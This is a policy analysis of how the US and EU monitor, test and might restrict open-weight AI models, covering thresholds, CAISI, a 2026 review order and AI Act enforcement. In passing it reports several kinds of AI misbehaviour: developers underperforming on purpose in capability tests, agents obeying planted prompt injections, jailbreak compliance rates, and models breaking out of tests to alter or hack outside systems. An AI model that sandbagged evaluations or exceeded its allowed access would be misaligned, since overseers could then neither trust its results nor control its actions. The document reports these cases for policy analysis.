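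The incident adds less to C than it seems to. GLM-5.2 was already public, so restricting a later model would not have taken it away from Hugging Face. Only the extra help the later model would have given belongs in C, just as only the extra harm belongs in L. Nobody has measured that help. Commey (2026) points out in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that there was no matched comparison between models, and that nobody knows how often closed models refuse such work or how long an exemption would have taken to arrange.

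Governments and developers can also lower C. OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its trusted-access programme for cybersecurity only after the attack (OpenAI, 2026). If defenders had such access in advance, a restriction on open weights would hinder them less, though they would still have to send sensitive data to another company. Commey suggests that critical organisations could instead keep a vetted model on their own servers, without the developer having to publish it.

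Commey's main argument is that the value of a restriction depends on whom it delays. Attackers with money may be able to steal a model, copy a hosted one by training on its answers, or use a foreign equivalent. Small defenders often can't. In one of his invented examples, sophisticated attackers take six months on average to find a substitute and defenders take two years. If substitutes arrive at a constant average rate, the chance that a group still has none after t years is

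e^(−t / average wait in years)

After one year, that is about 14% for attackers and 61% for defenders, so the restriction mostly holds back defenders. This reverses if the model is five times as useful to attackers as to defenders, since 5 × 0.135 ≈ 0.68, which is more than 0.61. The conclusion may also fail for amateur attackers, who usually have no other way to get the capability and so gain the most from publication.

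### Automatic thresholds and thresholds that start a review

Under NTIA's design, officials must consider a response when a threshold is crossed, but they need not adopt one. A government could instead decide in advance what response each threshold requires. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives an example for companies or regulators. If a model's advice could give a malicious person a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon, its developer may deploy it only in ways that reliably prevent even determined users from getting that advice. The developer must also store the weights where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain them. Publishing the weights would make this impossible, so the commitment would rule out open weights for any such model.

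The Carnegie proposal allows for a buffer, so that the restrictions apply once tests suggest a model is getting close to the dangerous capability. Testers have to use harmless substitutes for the most dangerous laboratory work, or simply ask the model questions, so some dangerous models could pass. A buffer catches some of these models but also produces more false alarms.

Koessler and colleagues note that thresholds fixed in advance make it harder to ignore a bad result or to decide afterwards that the risk is acceptable. Developers can also see what would trigger restrictions before they spend money on a release. But fixed thresholds give developers a reason to produce low estimates of risk. A developer that runs its own tests could stay below an automatic threshold by making little effort to draw out its model's full abilities. A model might also cross the threshold by recalling answers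 from its training data, even if it couldn't help with a real weapon.

Automatically restricting a model when it crosses a capability threshold can be a mistake even if the test measured its capability accurately. Commey calls a capability threshold "a coherent trigger but an incomplete rule", because two equally capable models can warrant different policies. For example, restricting a model achieves much less if attackers already have a substitute for it. Koessler and colleagues conclude that risk thresholds should inform decisions but not determine them.

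Full discretion has a serious weakness for open weights, because a review that takes too long has the same result as a decision to allow publication. A sensible compromise is to make a short pause automatic and leave the longer restriction to officials. In the invented example, the developers of the 90 harmless models that the test flags would lose a few weeks, and officials could use that time to run better tests. The law would have to specify what happens if officials miss the deadline. The case for extending the pause is strong when L is many times C and weak when they are similar.

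### Graded responses

A ban is one of several possible responses, and a milder one justifies a lower threshold. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that L = 9C and that the government can delay publication for a while. The delay costs a fifth as much as a ban and prevents half as much harm. It is better than doing nothing when

p > 0.2C / (0.2C + 4.5C) ≈ 4%

A ban costs an extra 0.8C and prevents a further 4.5C of harm, so it is better than the delay when

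p > 0.8C / (0.8C + 4.5C) ≈ 15%

A model that the test has cleared (2.4%) can be released, an untested one (10%) has to wait, and a flagged one (47%) stays unpublished. If a ban were the only option, the untested model would be exactly at the threshold, and a slightly different estimate would change the decision. A middle option makes the decision less sensitive to uncertain numbers.

Another middle option besides delay, suggested by Özcan and colleagues, is to let only approved researchers download the most capable models, as some medical databases do with patient data. Other researchers could experiment in a controlled environment without receiving the weights. This would preserve much of the research value and so reduce C, but a single recipient can make the weights public by leaking them.

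A developer can also give selected defenders the model first and publish it later. This helps only if the defenders put protection in place before attackers get a substitute and before the general release. If defenders take two years on average and attackers three months, a one-year head start has only an 11% chance of working under Commey's formula. An unlimited head start would barely improve those odds, because the attackers are eight times as fast. A government that chooses this option should therefore judge it by how many systems defenders have protected.

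Commey compared four release policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Open weights with default safeguards was the best policy in 44% of them, a head start for defenders in 31%, hosted or otherwise controlled access in 18%, and open weights with minimal restrictions in 7%. These shares are not probabilities, and they depend heavily on the ranges he chose for the assumptions. With wider ranges, controlled access was best in 32% of combinations. But every policy was best under some plausible-looking assumptions, so governments have reason to prepare several responses.

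The right response can also change after the decision. Commey lists events that should reopen the decision, including the release of comparable foreign weights, a large fall in the cost of running models, and defenders' failure to deploy the protection they promised. Comparable foreign weights would usually weaken the case for a restriction. If defenders have not used their head start, officials have to decide whether more time would help or whether attackers will soon have the capability anyway.

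## What the United States built after 2024

Any rule for restricting open weights requires someone to run tests and maintain thresholds. In July 2024 the US government was not ready to do either. NTIA admitted that the government did not "currently have the capacity to monitor and effectively respond" to many risks from foundation models, and a significant part of its advice was to increase that capacity. By December 2026 the government had a small testing centre and a voluntary review of new closed models, but it had built much less of what NTIA wanted for open weights.

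### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

The Commerce Department announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, two days after President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, and put it inside NIST, the department's standards agency. NTIA was counting on the institute to test leading models before and after release. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the institute early access to their models. By the end of the year, the institute and its British counterpart had jointly tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

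When President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, the plan for compulsory reporting to BIS lost its basis, but the institute remained. On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its new mandate was to make voluntary agreements with developers, lead unclassified tests for risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and assess foreign AI systems, including for hidden backdoors and foreign influence.

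In July 2025, the White House set out its policy on open weights in *America's AI Action Plan*. The plan let developers decide whether to publish their models' weights, as NTIA had. NTIA had treated openness as a default to keep under review, but the plan treated it as a goal. It argued that American open models could become a world standard, and told agencies to help researchers get computing power and help small businesses adopt open models. It asked CAISI to test frontier models for national security risks, but set no threshold at which the government would reconsider its support for open weights.

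CAISI published its first major test of Chinese open-weight models on 30 September 2025. It compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones, including the open-weight gpt-oss, on 19 benchmarks. Agents built on DeepSeek's R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as those built on the American frontier models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were working on. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

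Those results are most useful to a company deciding whether to use DeepSeek. An agent that obeys planted instructions endangers whoever runs it, whereas NTIA wanted to know what a malicious user gains from the weights. The jailbreak result is closer to that question, but users can strip the safeguards from any open-weight model. CAISI's later exploit tests on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 measured a capability for which a government could set a threshold.

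The centre has had trouble keeping a leader. The government hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press story from November. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, according to Bennet's *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, then became acting director and still held both jobs in November. By then the centre had another new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the president's preferred term for AI).

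The Associated Press also reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research, and that Congress began asking why in August. But NIST later updated its list of the centre's publications with the GLM-5.3 assessment and the draft guide to measuring uplift.

Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political appointees could soften or suppress findings that embarrass the industry. Others hope that being closer to the president will bring the centre more attention and money. Both could happen, but the first is more serious for a monitoring regime, because other countries and the courts have less reason to accept a restriction if they suspect that politicians chose which results to release.

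### The voluntary review of 2026

NTIA wanted the government to encourage audits of the most capable closed models and, where the law allowed, to require them. The closest the government has come is a review created under Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026.

The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the hacking abilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers signals intelligence and protects military networks, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask the government whether an unfinished model qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners.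 The government and the developer choose those partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure can use the model to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems before its general release.

The access period ends when the trusted partners get the model, which may be some time before the public does. Early access could lengthen NTIA's policymaking runway for open weights. Estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones start from the closed model's release or announcement, so officials who see the model a month or more earlier gain that much extra time. The extra time helps only if the NSA shares what it learns with whoever would decide on open weights. The order allows the agency to share assessments with developers and researchers, but it doesn't mention open weights or tie any test result to a decision about them.

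The administration finished the framework on 1 August and showed it to selected technology companies that month, but did not publish it. It generally left smaller companies and open-source developers out of the preview. More than 25 organisations from left and right wrote to the White House asking for the framework's release, as Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It remained unpublished in mid-October.

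### Whom the exemption covers

Outsiders know about the framework's scope from people who spoke to reporters anonymously. In *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026), three of them said the review would not apply to open-weight models. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) describes a narrower exemption, for open-weight models made by American companies, so it is unclear whether Chinese open-weight models are exempt too.

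Drawing on American coverage, China's state news agency Xinhua reports in *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) that the White House review framework covers only closed American models that show "state-of-the-art" hacking ability on benchmarks. A Chinese open-weight model would then fall outside the review both because it is foreign and because it is open. Xinhua adds that an open-weight model might have to be reviewed later if its abilities jumped.

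The exemption's current status is uncertain. On 13 October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* that outsiders still did not know what the framework covered. The August reports remain the best evidence that open-weight models are exempt, and the White House could narrow or drop the exemption without telling the public.

Even the reported terms leave it unclear which models would be exempt. Many developers host a model before they publish its weights, and during that period the model is closed. If the exemption depends on what a developer plans to do later, an American company could avoid review by promising to publish. If it depends on the model's status on launch day, review would cover companies that host first but not those that publish immediately. That would penalise hosting first, the practice that gives outsiders the most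 warning.

The phrase "state-of-the-art" creates another difficulty, even without an exemption. If it means the best current models, the threshold rises whenever closed models improve, and an open-weight model that trails by six months never reaches it. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones within four months of the first closed model to do so, but by then it was well behind the leaders. Open-weight models progressing steadily in this way would eventually reach a fixed threshold but not a relative one. Because the NSA's threshold is secret, outsiders can't tell which kind it is.

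### For and against the exemption

The argument for the exemption that best fits NTIA's reasoning is that open-weight models trail closed ones. By Raschka's measure, Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model in early December, was nearly six months behind the closed frontier when it was released. By the time such a model appears, the NSA has probably already seen a closed model with similar abilities, and defenders have had months to prepare. Reviewing the open model would then delay its developer by up to 30 days, and officials would learn fairly little from it.

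The R Street Institute's *Model Panic*, from a free-market think tank, makes a related argument that controls on a particular model don't contain what it can do. It cites Anthropic's decision to give Claude Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, in a programme called Glasswing. Within weeks, the security firms Vidoc and Aisle got comparable results on the same code by running several older open-weight models together. This weakens the case that holding back one model protects the public. If older open-weight models can match a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous to release widely, though, the government has more reason to test open-weight models, including in combination, than to exempt them. The result may also overstate their abilities, because it is easier to find flaws in code where another model has just found some than to search with no idea where to start.

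Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), written shortly before the exemption became known, argues that Washington keeps targeting the wrong thing. The government's complaints about Chinese developers concerned fraudulent access to American models and smuggled chips, and it could punish both without restricting open weights. This is a fair criticism of banning open weights to settle a dispute about copying, but it does not address what people can do with the weights once they are public.

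In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) argues against the exemption. MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, also opposes a general ban on open models. He attributes the exemption partly to a campaign by the chipmaker Nvidia and the newly formed Little Tech Association against possible export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open models. He thinks the campaign was right to oppose a ban but "overshot its mark", because the government could review open models for safety without banning them.

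MacCarthy's best example is Meta's Muse Spark. Version 1.1, a closed model, reached the internet during a cybersecurity test because of an outside tester's configuration error, and altered another company's internal systems. Meta disclosed this on 5 August, weeks after it began selling access to the model. It planned to publish the weights of version 1.2. MacCarthy sees no sense in giving the newer version less scrutiny just because its weights would be open, which would let more people run it.

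The argument from the lag fails if a company publishes a model close to the frontier, because earlier closed models would then have given the government little warning. A company that builds its own closed models, as the maker of Muse Spark 1.2 does, could publish such a model.

One of two objections MacCarthy considers is that safety reviews of open models are pointless because anyone can remove the guardrails. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI asked a Chinese open-weight model without guardrails how to make poliovirus to start a pandemic, and it answered, though this doesn't show whether the answer would have worked. MacCarthy replies that people can also defeat the safeguards of closed models by fine-tuning them or training another model on their outputs. This is his weakest point, because the developer of a closed model can detect some of these attempts and cut off access.

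A better reply is that the review described in the order measures how well a model can hack and gives defenders a head start, and neither purpose depends on guardrails. The head start matters more for an open-weight model because its developer cannot extend it after publication, whereas the developer of a closed model can keep restricting access after launch if defenders need longer.

The other objection is that nobody can enforce a ban on published weights. MacCarthy answers that most people get large models from platforms such as Hugging Face or run them on servers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which must obey American law. A ban would therefore keep a dangerous model from most ordinary users, though not from a foreign intelligence service with its own copy and computers. For offshore companies, he relies on cooperation with China. To give China a reason to cooperate,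 he suggests requiring a safety review before any model can be sold in the United States.

But the enforcement problem hardly affects a review of American models before release, because no public copies exist yet and the government needs only to ask the developer to wait. MacCarthy considers the current framework voluntary in name only, since a company that refuses might face export controls or some other intervention. The same pressure should work on an American company that is about to publish its weights.

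On balance, a conditional exemption makes more sense than a full one, which is hard to defend. American open-weight models that are clearly less capable than an already reviewed closed model could skip the review process, while those near the frontier would go through it. Xinhua's account suggests that the White House may be considering something similar. Officials would have to give every serious candidate at least a short test before release to learn how capable it was. They would also have to publish the terms, because otherwise a small developer whose model suddenly improved might become subject to rules that only its largest competitors had read.

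### Thresholds, the lag and research

The 2026 order provides for only one part of NTIA's portfolio of risk cases, the NSA's cyber threshold. The threshold covers only cyber risk, and officials use it to decide which closed models to invite for review, not when to consider a response such as restricting open weights. No federal agency has published such a portfolio, even in redacted form.

A government has good reasons to keep some of its testing secret. A list of the exact tasks that a model must fail would help a developer train it to fail them, and a detailed biological risk case could help an attacker. But if the thresholds are secret, developers can't plan for them, and outside scientists can't point out a badly chosen one that the testing agency has missed. A government could publish the risks, the kinds of test and the likely responses while keeping the tasks classified.

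Tracking of the open-closed lag is further along. CAISI and UK AISI's joint assessment of Kimi K3 includes a chart that plots the cyber ability of the most capable Chinese models over time against a trend line for American frontier models. Since the leading Chinese models are mostly open-weight and the leading American ones are closed, the chart roughly measures the lag. But because it sorts models by country, it would no longer show how long officials have before a capability becomes public if an American open-weight model took the lead among open models, or if a Chinese company closed its best one. CAISI could fix this just by labeling each model as open or closed. Comparable tracking for biology would take much more work because the tests are slower.

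NTIA also wanted research inside and outside government on the models and their social and legal effects. For outside researchers, it favoured the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a programme that gives scientists access to computing power and data. The National Science Foundation is setting up a NAIRR operations centre, which the University of California San Diego and the University of Texas at Austin will run (Jamison, 2026, *NSF Creates Operations Center for AI Research Resource*). NAIRR helps academics who want to study open models, but it does not direct anyone to study the risks of the next release.

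The president has asked for two broader studies. His Council of Advisors on Science and Technology is preparing a report on AI risks. DiMolfetta (2026) writes in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* that a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, has 120 days to report on risks and opportunities. Counting from the article's date, 5 October, the task force would finish in early February 2027. Four months is reasonable for a study of this breadth, but it is also the shortest lag that AISI measured for hacking, so an open-weight model could match a new closed one before the task force reports.

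### Staff and readiness to act

CAISI receives $10 million a year, according to ABC News, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. If a specialist costs $250,000 a year in pay and overheads, $10 million would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing. Wages are a bigger obstacle than the cost of running tests, because people who can build a simulated company network or judge a biological protocol could earn far more at the companies whose models they test.

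NTIA had hoped to continue the hiring drive begun under Executive Order 14110, and wanted social scientists and lawyers as well as engineers. The 2026 order expands only a programme for recruiting cybersecurity specialists. They could help test models' hacking ability, but they could not judge whether the First Amendment protects the publication of weights. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee advanced a bill in June to establish CAISI in law and authorise its funding. Without such a law, each administration can rename the centre or change its job.

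The last of NTIA's steps was to act, and the 2026 order prepares some responses to cyber risks without restricting the weights. It told agencies to set up a clearinghouse, with volunteers from industry, to find software flaws and coordinate fixes. It also told them to help organisations such as rural hospitals and local utilities get defensive tools. These measures would reduce the harm from open-weight models regardless of where the models came from. The order contains nothing similar for biology, where NTIA had suggested controls on physical materials.

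The order creates no way to stop or delay a release, and states that its section on frontier models does not authorise any mandatory licence or approval for developing or publishing a model. In September the president instead asked leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, without explaining how the government would check on them. Six frontier developers joined. Daws reports that Clayton may let the industry set up its own body to write safety and security standards. Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, has urged the new task force to include the security of open weights in its work.

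| What NTIA recommended | Status in December 2026 | What exists |
|---|---|---|
| Test closed models as a preview of open ones | Partly built | CAISI's agreements with developers and the voluntary review; cyber results are classified |
| Set criteria for testing models before their weights are public | Absent | Open-weight models are reportedly exempt from the review |
| Require independent audits where appropriate | Absent | Access for outside testers depends on developers |
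| Do and fund research on risks | Partly built | CAISI's tests, a draft guide to measuring uplift, NAIRR and two White House studies |
| Keep a portfolio of risks with thresholds and responses | Absent, apart from one secret cyber threshold | The threshold selects closed models for review |
| Track the open-closed lag | Partly built | A CAISI chart of cyber ability that compares countries |
| Hire experts from many fields | Partly built | A centre with $10 million a year and an acting director; extra recruitment for cybersecurity only |
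| Prepare responses other than restricting weights | Partly built | Plans to find and fix software flaws; nothing comparable in the order for biology |
| Be ready to restrict weights | Absent from the new review | The order authorises no mandatory licence or approval |
| Promote the benefits of openness | Built | The AI Action Plan's support for open models, and NAIRR |

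## How the EU monitors open-weight models

The European Union requires much of what the United States leaves to developers. Under its 2024 AI Act, developers that put the most capable general-purpose models on the EU market must notify the European Commission (the EU's executive), test the models and reduce their risks, even if the weights are public. The Commission can also tell a developer to withdraw a model. But the Act doesn't ban open weights at any level of capability, and developers don't need the Commission's approval to publish them.

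### Which models the strict rules cover

The EU AI Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with systemic risk. Under Article 51, a model is in this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or if the Commission designates it as having equivalent capabilities or impact.

Designation matters for open weights because an efficient model can stay below the compute threshold. DeepSeek reported that it trained V3, the model underneath R1, on 14.8 trillion tokens and that V3 uses about 37 billion parameters for each token. Multiplying these two figures by six, a rule of thumb for estimating training compute (C ≈ 6 × N × D), gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the threshold. Yet OpenAI used a version of R1 as the open-weight baseline when it tested gpt-oss for biological risk.

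The European Commission's criteria for designation include test results, the number of users and access to tools. In its answers to common questions, the Commission adds that a model's autonomy can be decisive. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the market once it has 10,000 registered business users in the EU. User numbers work better for hosted services than for open-weight models, because people can download weights without registering.

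A developer above the compute threshold can argue that its model is an exception. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so an open-weight developer could argue that its model doesn't qualify because it trails the best closed models by six months. Even if true, this may be a poor reason to exempt the model, because a model six months behind can still be dangerous. The Commission can reject the argument or designate the model anyway.

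The European Commission can also change the threshold, which it says is under review. The European Parliament and the member states' governments would have three months to object to a change, and either could extend that to six. Designating a single worrying model should be quicker than changing the threshold.

### Notification

Under *Article 52* of the AI Act, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets the criterion for high-impact capabilities, or after it becomes known that the model will. Developers usually know early because they reserve computing power well before training, according to *Recital 112* in the Act's explanatory notes (reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya).

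In the earlier example, a developer starts training on 1 February and publishes the weights on 1 July. If it settles its computing plans on 10 January, the notice is due by 24 January, more than five months before publication. California and New York get far less warning. However, the notice only has to show that the model meets the criterion. It needn't mention a release date or a plan to publish the weights, and test results don't exist yet. The developer doesn't have to wait for a reply.

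The Commission also depends on developers to count their own computing operations honestly. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter in which researchers, campaign groups and two members of the European Parliament criticise this reliance on self-reporting and ask the EU to build the capacity to check companies' computing figures and test results.

### What open-source models are excused from

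*Article 53* sets duties for developers of all general-purpose models, but exempts developers of open-source models from two of them. Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* lists a third exemption, from the Article 54 requirement that developers outside the EU appoint a representative inside it. None of these exemptions apply to models with systemic risk.

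| Duty | Open-source model without systemic risk | Open-source model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the authorities | Exempt | Applies |
| Documentation for companies that build on the model | Exempt | Applies |
| EU representative, for developers based elsewhere | Exempt | Applies |
| Copyright policy | Applies | Applies |
| Public summary of the training data | Applies | Applies |
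| Evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports and security | Does not apply | Applies |

To qualify, a developer must publish the model's weights and information on its architecture and use, under a licence that lets people use, modify and distribute the model. Some open-weight models probably don't qualify. For example, Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 requires some businesses that sell access to the model to enter a separate agreement.

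Under *Recital 104*, the exemptions end once a model presents a systemic risk, because its transparency and open licence are then not sufficient grounds to excuse it from the rules. This makes sense because publishing a model's weights partly serves the purpose of documentation, which is to help other people understand the model, but does nothing to make a dangerous model safer. The reported American exemption for open-weight models takes the opposite approach.

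### What the duties mean for published weights

Under Article 55, developers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate the model, including with adversarial tests; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents without undue delay; and protect the model and its infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity. The duty to assess risk covers a model's development, release and use, so a developer that already hosts a model should reassess its risks before publishing the weights.

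The details are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign has to show the Commission another adequate way of complying. That July, Meta, then the best-known American publisher of open weights, declined to sign.

Under the Code, a developer defines risk levels by what a model can do and decides in advance which risks it will accept. It may release the model only if the remaining risks are acceptable, with a margin for error. This resembles NTIA's portfolio of thresholds, except that each company sets its own.

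Under the Code, safeguards have to be robust enough against attacks such as fine-tuning, given how the developer plans to release the model. This standard is demanding for open weights, because a developer can't rely on refusals that further training can remove. It has to show that the model would lack the dangerous capability even after someone trained it for harm, or that the resulting risk would be acceptable for some other reason. The Code also suggests widening access in stages, which can include withholding the weights at first.

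Cybersecurity is the only duty that ends when a signatory publishes its model's weights. The signatory must protect the weights from theft until it publishes or securely deletes them. It can also skip these protections if its model is less capable than one that people can already download. This exemption is a marginal-risk test, since a thief would gain little beyond what is already available.

Incident reporting still applies after a developer publishes a model's weights, but it becomes much less useful. The Code gives developers between two and 15 days, depending on the harm, to make a first report after they learn that their model was involved. If the model was a downloaded copy, the developer may have to rely on public forums, known malware and other people's investigations to learn this, and may never find out.

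A signatory also has to say who is responsible for risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains the four roles: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. A developer of open weights needs to assign these roles before release, because the risk owner can't undo the release afterwards.

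### From a warning to an order

The EU has a scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts that can formally warn it about AI models, for example if one could help an amateur make a pathogen. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), the panel can send a "qualified alert" if a simple majority of its members agrees. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, then has two weeks to process the alert. If the office asks for more information, the two weeks start only when that information arrives. The Commission can also act without an alert.

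Officials would probably start by asking the developer for documents under *Article 91*. If these are not enough to judge compliance, or if officials want to investigate a systemic risk, *Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate the model after consulting the AI Board, which is made up of member-state representatives. The Commission can appoint outside experts and demand access to the model through the developer's service, or to its source code. Anyone can test a model whose weights are public, so this power matters most before an open-weight developer publishes them. Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* reports that the Commission has drafted detailed rules for these evaluations.

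Article 93 allows the Commission to "request" that a developer reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and the Commission can fine a developer that refuses. The Commission must carry out an evaluation before it requests measures to reduce a systemic risk. It can request that a model be restricted or withdrawn without one, as long as this is "necessary and appropriate". Under that wording, officials could act on an imminent release before finishing their tests, although the developer could challenge them in the EU's courts.

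Developers also have the procedural rights in the EU's general law on product checks, according to a recital reproduced by the legal documentation site Springlex. That law normally gives a company at least ten working days to respond before officials act, except in urgent cases. Without that exception, the wait would have been longer than the few days Moonshot planned to host Kimi K3 before publishing its weights.

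The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, a year after they began. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The €15 million limit applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million, including start-ups, because the Act's lower limits for small companies don't apply to these fines. A start-up with a turnover of €50 million could therefore be fined 30% of its turnover.

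### Withdrawing a model that people have already downloaded

An order to withdraw a published model can make the developer delete its download page, close its hosted service and stop releasing new versions. Some businesses would stop using the model for legal reasons, and some less determined users would give up looking for it. That might be worthwhile for a model that is easy to misuse and hard to find elsewhere. But nobody can recall the copies that people already have, and Article 93 applies only to the model's provider, meaning the company that put it on the market. The Commission would need another power to stop an unrelated cloud company from hosting the same files.

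These rules mostly don't apply to people who fine-tune a published model. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, they become providers only in exceptional cases. Under the Commission's guidelines, the usual threshold is fine-tuning with a third of the computing power used to train the original model, which is far more than it takes to remove a model's refusals.

The Commission has to act before publication if it wants to contain a model, but its powers are least certain at that stage. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), an article by a Chinese legal commentator, argues that this makes it unclear whether the duties apply to unreleased models. The notification rule suggests that they do, since it requires developers to report models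 they are still planning. A developer could still dispute an order by arguing that the duties don't cover unreleased models.

If a developer offers a model as a service in the EU before releasing its weights, the model is already on the market, so there is little doubt that the Commission can restrict it while the weights are still private. Article 93 also provides for a "structured dialogue" in which the developer offers commitments that the Commission can make binding. A binding promise to keep the weights private until further tests are finished would achieve much more than a later order to withdraw them. If the developer publishes the weights immediately, the model is beyond control as soon as it reaches the market.

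### Developers outside the EU

The Act applies to anyone who places a model on the EU market, wherever they are based. Once an open-weight model has systemic risk, a foreign developer needs a representative in the EU to give officials a point of contact. The Commission has influence over companies such as Meta and Google because they earn a lot of money in Europe.

The Commission has much less leverage over a developer with no European assets or customers than over one that has them. Such a company could ignore a fine, and the Commission couldn't easily collect it. Blocking access to the EU market, a serious threat to a company selling a service, is a weak one against a company giving files away, because Europeans could still download the model from a site elsewhere.

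Developers can also try to avoid the EU altogether. Meta's licence for Llama 4 does not give people and companies based in the EU rights to its multimodal models, which handle images as well as text. Such a licence would probably deter a European hospital but would not stop a criminal, and an EU restriction on a foreign model would have the same weakness.

### Enforcement so far

The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55. The office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which might reveal a model that its developer had failed to report.

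Huxiu reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and more than 30 other developers received requests, but that the Commission did not publish the full list of recipients. At least two of them, OpenAI and Google, publish weights. As far as is publicly known, the Commission had neither designated nor formally investigated an open-weight model by early December. It is harder to tell whether a developer has notified the Commission of one, because notifications are not public. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, which would show which open-weight models are in that class.

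Models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. They include Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024 and trained with 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly four times the threshold.

The best-known inquiry concerns closed models. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents hacked outside organisations. Lawyers dispute whether the AI Act applies, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). The outcome also matters for open weights, because a ruling that the Act doesn't cover testing before release would weaken the Commission at the only stage when it can contain an open-weight model.

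Uuk writes that by late November the Commission had asked both companies for more details, including the number of incidents. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that formal investigations could open that month. That would be about five months after the break-in at Hugging Face, a delay within the range AISI estimates for how long open models trail closed ones in hacking ability.

### The amendments of July 2026

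The EU amended the Act shortly before enforcement began, mainly to simplify it and delay some rules for high-risk systems. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) didn't change the classification and notification rules for models with systemic risk, their developers' duties, or the Commission's powers over them. It simplified how the Commission assesses codes of practice. According to a recital, these codes have limited legal effect, so a developer that signs one isn't presumed to be complying.

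The regulation also covers sexual images of real people made without their consent, a harm that NTIA's inquiry mostly had to leave out. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has prohibited AI systems intended to make such images, and systems that foreseeably make them and lack reasonable safeguards. If users get round the safeguards, the developer must take corrective measures that are reasonable given how it released the system, and the recitals specifically mention open-source releases. An image generator can therefore break the law however little compute was used to train it. But the prohibition covers AI systems, such as an app with a user interface, and may not apply to someone who publishes only the weights.

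The AI Office can now enter a company's premises and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover, but only over AI systems it supervises, such as those a company builds on its own general-purpose model. If a French company ran a chatbot on its own open-weight model, the Office could inspect the company's premises over the chatbot, but it would still have to use Article 93 of the AI Act to restrict the weights.

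## US legal powers to stop a release quickly

President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 gave officials no power to block a release. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export-control law to take two closed Anthropic models off the market within hours. The same law is much less certain to stop a developer from publishing weights, because it exempts most material that anyone can freely obtain.

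### The order to Anthropic

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an "is informed" letter signed by the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. The government uses these letters to notify a single company privately that it now needs a licence for a specified export. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that BIS can use them to avoid the public comment period that comes with a new regulation. It had previously used them to block sales of advanced chips to China.

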